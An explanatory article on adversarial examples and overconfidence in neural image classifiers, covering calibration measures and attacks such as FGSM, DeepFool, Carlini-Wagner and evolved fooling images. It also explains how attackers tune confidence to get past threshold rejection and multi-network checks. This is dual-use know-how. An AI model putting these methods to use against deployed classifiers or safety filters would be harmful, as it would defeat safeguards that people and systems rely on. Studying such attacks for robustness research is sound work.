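# Why neural classifiers are confidently wrong on adversarial inputs, and whether models can recognise their own limits

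## Confidence, adversarial inputs and three meanings of knowing one's limits

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. It also gives a confidence between 0 and 100%, which people usually read as the chance that the answer is right. Confidence can't be read this way for adversarial inputs, which someone has designed to make the classifier fail, because the wrong answers often come with a confidence close to 100%. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. Researchers have asked why the confidence is so high in such cases, and whether any method can get a model to lower its confidence, or decline to answer, when it can't classify an input reliably.

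Reliable confidence scores matter because people and machines act on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its vision network's confidence is low, and a diagnostic network, whose low-confidence cases should go to a doctor. Neither safeguard works if the network's confidence stays high when its answer is wrong.

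### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

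If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The top class gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Multiplying every logit by five keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top class's probability to 99.3%. Anything that scales up the logits therefore raises the model's confidence, even though its prediction stays the same.

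Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many confident errors to the softmax's fast-growing exponential, since a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities a lot. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The softmax does not measure whether the input looks like a digit. It also cannot output "none of these", so a classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog" must divide 100% between them even for a picture of a fox, and its confidence in the likelier class can never fall below 50%.

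### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is a normal input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines "slightly" as within a distance epsilon of the original input. This distance is called the perturbation budget. For images, the budget usually limits the change to each pixel. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) explains that under this limit the attacker may not change any pixel by more than epsilon. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight steps in every pixel at once.

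A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise, such as static or an abstract pattern, but that a classifier assigns to some class with high confidence. There is no original image that it has to resemble.

Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those a model was trained on, form a wider category that can arise without an attacker. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, university lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs. A house is out of distribution for this network, and so is a dog of a breed missing from the training photographs. The missing breed is harder to detect because it is closer to what the network has learned. Fooling images are clearly out of distribution, but it is less clear whether adversarial examples are, since they look like ordinary photographs to a person.

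Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the attacker has the model's parameters. The attacker can use them to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the model's error, and then change every pixel accordingly. A black-box attacker has only partial information and often can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Each query takes time and money, as *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out, so black-box attackers try to use few. Security against white-box attacks is the stronger guarantee, but security against black-box attacks is easier to achieve and may be enough for a system whose owner keeps the parameters secret.

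### Measuring confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees, on average, with how often it is right. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No single prediction can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The property belongs to a set of them.

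The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads. With five bins of equal width, the two lowest are empty and the other three are as follows.

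| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The unrounded values in the last column add up to an ECE of 0.104. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The result depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18, mostly because the wrong answer with 0.92 confidence is then alone in its bin.

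A worse weakness of ECE is that it can be 0 even when a model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats.

*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common way to improve calibration. The method divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. For example, logits of 10, 5 and 0 give a confidence of 99.3%. A temperature of 5 turns them into 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence to 66.5%. Engineers choose $T$ after training, using held-out labelled examples. The best value is usually above 1 because neural networks are commonly overconfident. Scaling does not change the order of the classes, so the model's answers, including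 its mistakes, stay the same.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen normal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose three normal inputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two bad ones have 0.90 and 0.50. The normal input has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

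A confidence score can rank inputs well even when its values are misleading. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise test, the AUROC was 0.90 despite the 91% average confidence on noise, because real digits mostly scored even higher. A high AUROC can also coexist with many failures. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports an attack on a detector of AI-generated images that lowered the AUROC only from 0.997 to 0.938 but raised the share of fakes that passed as real from 1% to 36%.

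### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain because the data are noisy, which is called data (or aleatoric) uncertainty, or because it has not learned enough, which is called model (or epistemic) uncertainty. More information would reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro compares data uncertainty to measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading differs a little and further readings are just as noisy. Data uncertainty also arises when human annotators disagree on labels. The example for model uncertainty is a training set with 100 dogs and a single cat. The network will do badly on cats, and training it on more pictures of cats would fix this.

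Softmax confidence does not distinguish ambiguity in the input from the model's own uncertainty. A 50–50 split between "cat" and "dog" may mean that the photograph is blurred or that the animal is unlike anything in the training set. An unfamiliar input is more dangerous when the network confidently assigns it to one class. Model uncertainty should be high in that case, but it is hard to teach or check because it has no correct value to use as a label. Disagreement among annotators can measure how ambiguous a picture is, but not what a particular network has failed to learn.

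Missing knowledge explains errors on adversarial examples more naturally than ambiguity in the input does. Annotators would easily agree on the label of the altered panda picture.

### Three things "knowing one's limits" can mean

People say that a model knows its limits when it is calibrated. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The forecaster can meet this standard without knowing which of those days will stay dry.

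In a more demanding sense, a model knows its limits if it has low confidence on the particular inputs it cannot handle, or abstains (declines to answer). Systems usually do this with a threshold, for example by accepting answers with confidence above 90% and sending the rest to a person. This can fail even without an attacker. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing pictures still received very low uncertainty, so a threshold would have let them through.

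Finally, a language model can explicitly report on its own knowledge by writing "I don't know" or "I am 60% sure". This phrase or number is called its verbal confidence. The report is generated text, so it can be wrong like any other text, and an attacker can target it. An ordinary image classifier has no output for such a report. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a method of eliciting confidence that was better calibrated than the alternatives and found it more vulnerable to attack.

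A model can be calibrated without being less confident when it is wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Pavlovic's model that always answers "cat" is calibrated, but its confidence cannot flag any of its errors. A ten-class model could instead have 70% confidence whenever it is right and 30% whenever it is wrong. A threshold of 50% would then catch every mistake, giving a perfect AUROC of 1, but the ECE would be 0.30, which is poor.

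### Why good calibration does not protect against chosen inputs

Suppose a classifier assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 test photographs and gets 9,900 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on this set. Someone who knows which 100 photographs it gets wrong can submit only those. The classifier is then wrong every time at 99% confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.99 without any change to the model.

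An attacker can create errors rather than wait for them to occur naturally. Calibration is measured as an average that weights each input by how often it occurs. A photograph with one exact pattern of tiny pixel changes almost never occurs by accident, so it has almost no weight in that average, and a model can give it any confidence and remain calibrated.

Calibration is an average over inputs, so a change in the mix of inputs can upset it even without an attacker. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, a blog post about a commercial classifier, Molas (2026) observes that two companies may define spam identically and still receive different mixes of email. The same model, with the same outputs, can then be calibrated for one company and not for the other. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to set the temperature and to test it come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling offers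 no protection when that assumption fails. If an attacker finds an input with logits of 60, 10 and 0, a temperature of 5 reduces them to 12, 2 and 0, and the confidence is still above 99.99%.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted class, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal them. The attacks could alter each image only within a set perturbation budget. On untouched photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the standard image network ResNet50 had a calibration error of 3.70%. With a budget of 2/255, an attack that lowered the probability of the true class raised the error to 47.23%. Part of that rise comes from correct predictions that lost confidence, so 47.23% is not the share of predictions that were confidently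 wrong.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs, helped somewhat. The error under the same budget peaked at 13.54%, but it was already 9.03% before any attack, compared with 3.70% for the ordinary network. A model can also have high robust accuracy, meaning that it still gets most inputs right under the worst change within the budget, while attacks can still change its confidence greatly. *CalCErt* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, calls the neglect of this gap "a critical omission", because decisions in healthcare often depend on the model's confidence.

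A model's worst case is also harder to test than its average case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average-case robustness, but that random sampling does not work for the worst case. Similarly, a sample of ordinary inputs will show whether a model is calibrated on such inputs, but not how high its confidence can go on a wrong answer. Learning that requires either proving an upper limit or searching for the worst input, and the search may fail.

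## Laboratory demonstrations of confident errors

### The smallest change that alters a label

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

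$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The last condition keeps every pixel value within its valid range, so that the result is still an image.

Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a related quantity instead:

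$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l)$$

The loss falls as the network's probability for $l$ rises, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty on the size of the change. The researchers used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to adjust the pixels, and searched over values of $c$ to find a small change that still produced the label.

The method worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. These included small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. In one set of examples, AlexNet classified randomly chosen photographs correctly, then labelled all of them "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

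Random changes do far less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, people could hardly read them, but the network still classified 51% correctly. Changes found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%. This explains why ordinary testing had not exposed the problem. The researchers counted wrong labels but did not measure the networks' confidence in them.

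### One-step attacks and random noise

L-BFGS was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it at more than 50 seconds per image on one network for small colour photographs. The fast gradient sign method took 180 milliseconds on the same network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced this faster method, which computes the whole change in one step:

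$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training reduces, $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the true label. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether to raise or lower each pixel, and every pixel changes by exactly epsilon, whatever the size of its gradient.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes a test on a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change with an epsilon (the maximum change to any pixel value) of 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A system that accepted only answers above 90% confidence would have rejected the correct label and accepted the wrong one.

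The panda example does not by itself prove that an ordinary image file can carry such an attack. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. Carlini and Wagner (2016) removed this doubt in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by rounding their altered images to whole pixel values. They could still make Inception v3, another ImageNet network, assign any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

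Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked whole test sets and tested the same kinds of network on pure random noise. Since no class was right for the noise, they counted an error whenever the network gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Network and data | Error under attack | Average confidence under attack | Error on noise | Average confidence in errors on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers, MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
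| Maxout network, MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout network is a type of multi-layer neural network, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Epsilon, the size of the shift to each pixel, was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for MNIST, a quarter of the range from black to white. The altered MNIST digits look different, but people can still read them easily because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

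The maxout network resisted the attack on MNIST slightly better than the simple softmax classifier, but its average confidence was much higher. An operator who relied on confidence to catch mistakes would therefore have been worse off with the maxout network.

An output on noise counted as an error only when the network gave a class a probability above 50%, so the confidence reported for errors could not be below 50%. This hardly affects the maxout network's figure, because nearly all the samples counted as errors, and its average confidence over all 10,000 must have been between 91% and 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure for a different digit network, 91%, is very close to this. A more serious limitation is that the noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of the values outside the 0 to 1 range of an MNIST pixel, so most of these inputs could not have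 come from a picture of anything.

The networks did not assign the noise evenly to the classes. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors were noise labelled as fives, and none were labelled as eights. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were labelled as frogs, and no noise sample was labelled as an airplane, a ship or a horse. Goodfellow mentions another network that labelled roughly 70% of noise samples as horses, so the favoured class differs between networks.

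An attacker can target a particular class by adding one gradient step to the noise. On CIFAR-10, this produced the chosen class in 75.3% of attempts on average. Even for airplanes, the hardest class, it worked in 24.7% of attempts, or about one in four.

### Evolving fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced fooling images without using gradients. Their evolutionary algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class on which it scores higher. The algorithm needs only the network's scores, so it could in principle serve as a black-box attack.

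The researchers tried two encodings, or ways of representing an image. With the direct encoding, every pixel value mutates independently, and the search starts from random static. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One mutation to the CPPN can alter the whole picture, and its functions, such as sines and bell curves, tend to create repetition and symmetry. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with CPPNs by selecting the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their images would be recognisable too.

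LeNet, a digit classifier, had an error rate of 0.94% on real digits. In fewer than 50 generations, the direct encoding produced images of static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. The indirect encoding produced abstract strokes and bars that reached the same confidence within a few generations. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% with both encodings.

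AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool, perhaps because it had been trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the direct encoding, its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. The indirect encoding produced unrecognisable patterns with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

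Many of the patterns contain a feature of the object the network classified them as. The "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Some patterns repeat a feature many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly, even though a real photograph would rarely contain dozens of copies of one part of an object.

The search did worst on dogs and cats, which make up an unusually large share of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have learned these animals better because it saw more pictures of them. Or a pattern that scores high for "Japanese spaniel" may also score high for "Blenheim spaniel", so the softmax divides the probability between them. If the second explanation is right, the lower confidence comes from competition between similar labels, not from the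 network detecting a strange input.

The same researchers also started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and used gradients to adjust its pixels, raising the probability of a chosen class. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, but the network classified them with 99.99% confidence.

### Errors that several networks share

The experiments give limited support to the idea that a second network could check the first. If each network had its own weak spots, high confidence from both would mean more than high confidence from one.

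Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 MNIST digits in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third, with the same design as the first, on the other. They then made adversarial examples by changing images just enough to make the first network misclassify them, and tested these on the other two networks. The second network misclassified 26.2% of the examples and the third 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size produced error rates of 2.6% and 2.4%, close to the networks' normal rate of about 2%.

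Next they enlarged the changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 without altering their direction. The error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused fewer than 3% errors. A change just large enough to fool one network may not fool another, but a larger change in the same direction often does, even when the two networks share no training images.

Different networks can also make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a simple softmax classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers attribute much of this to both models responding almost linearly to their inputs.

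Fooling images transfer too, though fewer do so at very high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values. For ImageNet, 64.4% of the images evolved on one network got the same label from the other, but only 6.1% got at least 99% confidence from both. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, 20.7% of the images kept their label in one direction and 17.3% in the other, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

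Even if a system requires several networks to be confident at once, an attacker can search for images that satisfy all of them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average score of three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, the average confidence was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. For those 231 classes, each network's confidence must have been at least 70%, because none can exceed 100%. The test would have been harder with more varied networks, since CaffeNet is only a slight variation on AlexNet.

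Goodfellow and colleagues got a similar result with twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve together and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one member. Averaging the networks therefore gave little protection, even against attacks aimed at a single network.

### How attackers choose the confidence

A classifier's confidence on an adversarial example depends partly on when the attack stops. At any decision boundary, the classifier's top two classes have equal logits, so neither can have a probability above 50%. An attack that stops just past the boundary produces a low-confidence error, but continuing the attack usually produces a confident one.

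DeepFool is an attack that stops early. It treats the network as if it were linear around the current image. For a two-class linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the sign of $f(x)$ gives the class, the shortest path from $x$ to the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Real networks are nonlinear, so DeepFool takes this step, recalculates the slope at the new point and repeats until the label changes. It usually needs fewer than three rounds. Because the last step can land exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image just across.

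DeepFool's change gives the wrong class little confidence, as a simple case shows. Suppose a two-class classifier is exactly linear and the right class leads by 10 on the logit scale. Reaching the boundary removes this lead, and DeepFool's extra 2% puts the wrong class ahead by 0.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 55%. Compared with the change that just reaches the boundary, one 22% larger would give 90% confidence, one 46% larger would give 99%, and one twice as large would give 99.995%.

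This helps explain the high confidence of the fast gradient sign results. To fool GoogLeNet, DeepFool changed images by an average of 0.19% of their size, measured by Euclidean length. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, to fool the network on 90% of images. Part of the difference comes from the method's cruder choice of direction, but it also moves a fixed distance whether or not the label has already changed. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased epsilon for one digit, its logits changed along nearly straight segments and the predictions became increasingly extreme.

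Carlini and Wagner turned confidence into a setting. Their attack balances the size of the change against the following term, which it tries to make as small as possible:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$ for the altered image $x'$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The term falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others, until its lead reaches $\kappa$ (kappa). Beyond that point, enlarging the change to the image can't lower the term any further. With ten classes, a given lead over the runner-up restricts the confidence to the following ranges.

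| Lead of the target class (kappa) | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

Confidence is lowest when all nine other classes tie for second place, and highest when only one competitor has any noticeable probability. An attacker who sets kappa to 10 will therefore get near-certainty from any ten-class network on which the search succeeds, but the image has to change more. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes that high settings produce examples that no longer minimise the perturbation.

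Carlini and Wagner also measured how a classifier's output changes along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The logit of the wrong class targeted by the attack rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the probability of that class followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near zero for much of the way and then rose steeply, so confidence alone would give little warning before the label changed.

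Examples misclassified with higher confidence also transfer better between networks. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that fooled both rose steadily as they increased the confidence parameter kappa from 0 to 20, where it levelled off near 100%. An attacker without access to the target network therefore has a reason to aim for high confidence on a substitute.

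Once softmax confidence is close to 1, it no longer shows how far an attack has pushed the logits. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) made three altered versions of a picture of an arctic fox, all of which the ImageNet network ResNet-50 labelled "radio" with a confidence of 1. Their top logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, but the softmax output had already rounded to 1 in each case. The highest logit for any real photograph in the ImageNet validation set was about 52. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, a follow-up with 1,000 adversarial examples, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) found that ResNet-50's confidence jumped to almost 100% after a couple of the attack's 100 steps, while the logits kept rising over the rest.

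An attacker can also keep the confidence low. In the 2018 experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together, so the softmax divided the probability between them. Confidence stayed at about 0.6 even as the images became better at fooling a second network. A low score therefore does not mean the attack is weak, and a rule that flags only suspiciously high confidence would miss these images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes small changes that set all of the network's class probabilities to values the attacker picks.

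*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning, recommends attacks that make the smallest successful change for studying how sensitive a model is, and maximum-confidence attacks for assessing its security. Maximum-confidence attacks are also the relevant test for a system that rejects uncertain answers. If such a system rejects all of DeepFool's examples, this shows only that it can reject errors that were not designed to get past it.

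### Existence, cost and frequency

A successful search proves that the network confidently misclassifies at least one input. The experiments also show that finding one takes little computation. The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation, and none of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner tested took more than a few minutes per image. Their own attacks succeeded on every image they tried. The networks were image classifiers designed in 2015 or earlier, and some were tiny, so the exact percentages do not apply to neural networks in general.

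The attack results don't measure how often such errors occur in use. The maxout network misclassified 89.4% of test digits after the researchers altered every one with a single step of the attack. A post office that used the same network to read postcodes would see that rate only if someone altered every envelope. The rate in use depends mostly on how many people attack the system and what they gain by it, which a laboratory test of the network can't measure.

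Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line, but they did not know how often such inputs appear. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the comparison with rational numbers because in their tests the wrong label persisted over a wide range of epsilon, rather than appearing only at isolated points. But a region can be wide along one carefully chosen direction and still contain almost no ordinary photographs. Goodfellow agrees that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally, but says they would occur in practice when, for example, a spammer tries to get past a filter.

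The random-noise tests sampled inputs instead of searching for them, so the 98.35% error rate is a true frequency. However, it applies only to Gaussian noise, which a digit classifier would hardly ever receive. The result still shows that confident errors on meaningless inputs can be common and can be found without a search.

AlexNet's confidence was still informative about ordinary mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues found that, across the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, its median confidence was 86.7% when it was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. Rejecting predictions below 60% confidence would have caught more than half of those errors, but it would have accepted the typical evolved pattern, which had a confidence of 88.11%.

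## Theories of why the confidence is high

A theory of these errors has to explain why a tiny change to an image can make the network assign it to another class, and why the network is then so confident. It should also explain the high confidence on static, which has no correct label. Most proposed theories explain only part of this.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier, which multiplies every input value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total, or score, means one class and a negative score means the other. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the input $x$, the score becomes

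$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most epsilon. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds epsilon wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Every input then contributes a positive amount, and the total shift is

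$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to any single pixel stays below epsilon however large the image is, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an epsilon of 0.007, as in the panda example, the perturbation can shift the classifier's score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Suppose the score was +2, which a two-class softmax turns into 88% confidence. Changing each input in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight lowers the score to about −8.5, and the classifier gives the opposite class 99.98% confidence. A handwritten digit has only 784 pixels, so the same weights and epsilon would shift its score by about 0.05.

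Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because when each pixel moves up or down by epsilon at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are all about the same size. For the photograph, that is about 0.03, which is 388 times smaller than the worst case. Training on random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with epsilon randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.3%, hardly better than a network trained without noise.

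The derivation explains the confidence as well as the error. A linear score doesn't level off, so a change in the worst direction can carry the input far past the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence is high. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers prefer such functions because they make networks easier to train.

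### How linear real networks are

The formula makes the shift look large because it treats the normal score as fixed. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected that a network's normal activations also grow with the number of inputs, a point repeated in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018). A shift of 10.5 reverses a score of +2 but would barely change a score of +1,000. The explanation therefore requires more than linearity and a large $n$. The positive and negative contributions must also largely cancel on ordinary images, so that the normal score stays small compared with the worst-case shift.

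The number of input dimensions seems to matter in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares image datasets built to differ in dimension, and finds that vulnerability depends on dimension in a way that resembles a "curse of dimensionality". This result doesn't favour the linear explanation over several purely geometric theories, which also predict that high-dimensional inputs are easier to attack.

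Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every point at which a straight line through the input space passes between pieces. They applied it to the line between a test image and the version altered by the fast gradient sign method. The line crossed many pieces, whereas both ends would lie on the same piece if the network were truly linear around the image. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

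Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average error above 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks had fewer pieces along these lines, in some cases only a fifth as many. If excessive linearity made networks vulnerable, they should have had more. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the linearity theory's fundamental assumption.

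That is too strong for the version of the theory that matters here, because the attack requires a constant slope only along the direction in which the image moves, not a constant gradient. A gradient for a small colour photograph has 3,072 components, and most of them could change greatly while the wrong class's logit kept rising steadily along that line. Carlini and Wagner found a correlation above 0.9 between the distance moved and the target's logit, though for their own attack and not the one-step method. The measurements do rule out the simple picture in which an image and its altered version share one linear piece, and they show that $\varepsilon m n$ can't predict the size of the shift in a real network.

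### Why training makes the logits grow

The linear explanation depends on the size of the weights, and ordinary training tends to increase it. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one training example is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, this equals $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the lead of the correct logit over the other one. A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a lead of 5 gives 0.0067 and a lead of 10 gives 0.000045. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger lead is always slightly better.

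Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up the logits. Doubling the last layer's weights and offsets doubles every logit, and so doubles the correct class's lead over the others. This lowers the loss on every example without changing any answers. Misclassified examples limit this growth because doubling the logits raises their loss. If the correct class trails by 5, for instance, the loss rises from about 5 to about 10. Networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly have no misclassified training examples to limit the growth.

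With unlimited data, cross-entropy would favour probabilities that match the true class frequencies, because its average is lowest when they match. This applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. The training loss is an average over the training examples, so other inputs do not affect it. If two networks give the same probabilities on every training image, they have the same loss, and training does not directly favour a network that gives static a low probability for every class over one that labels it a frog with high probability.

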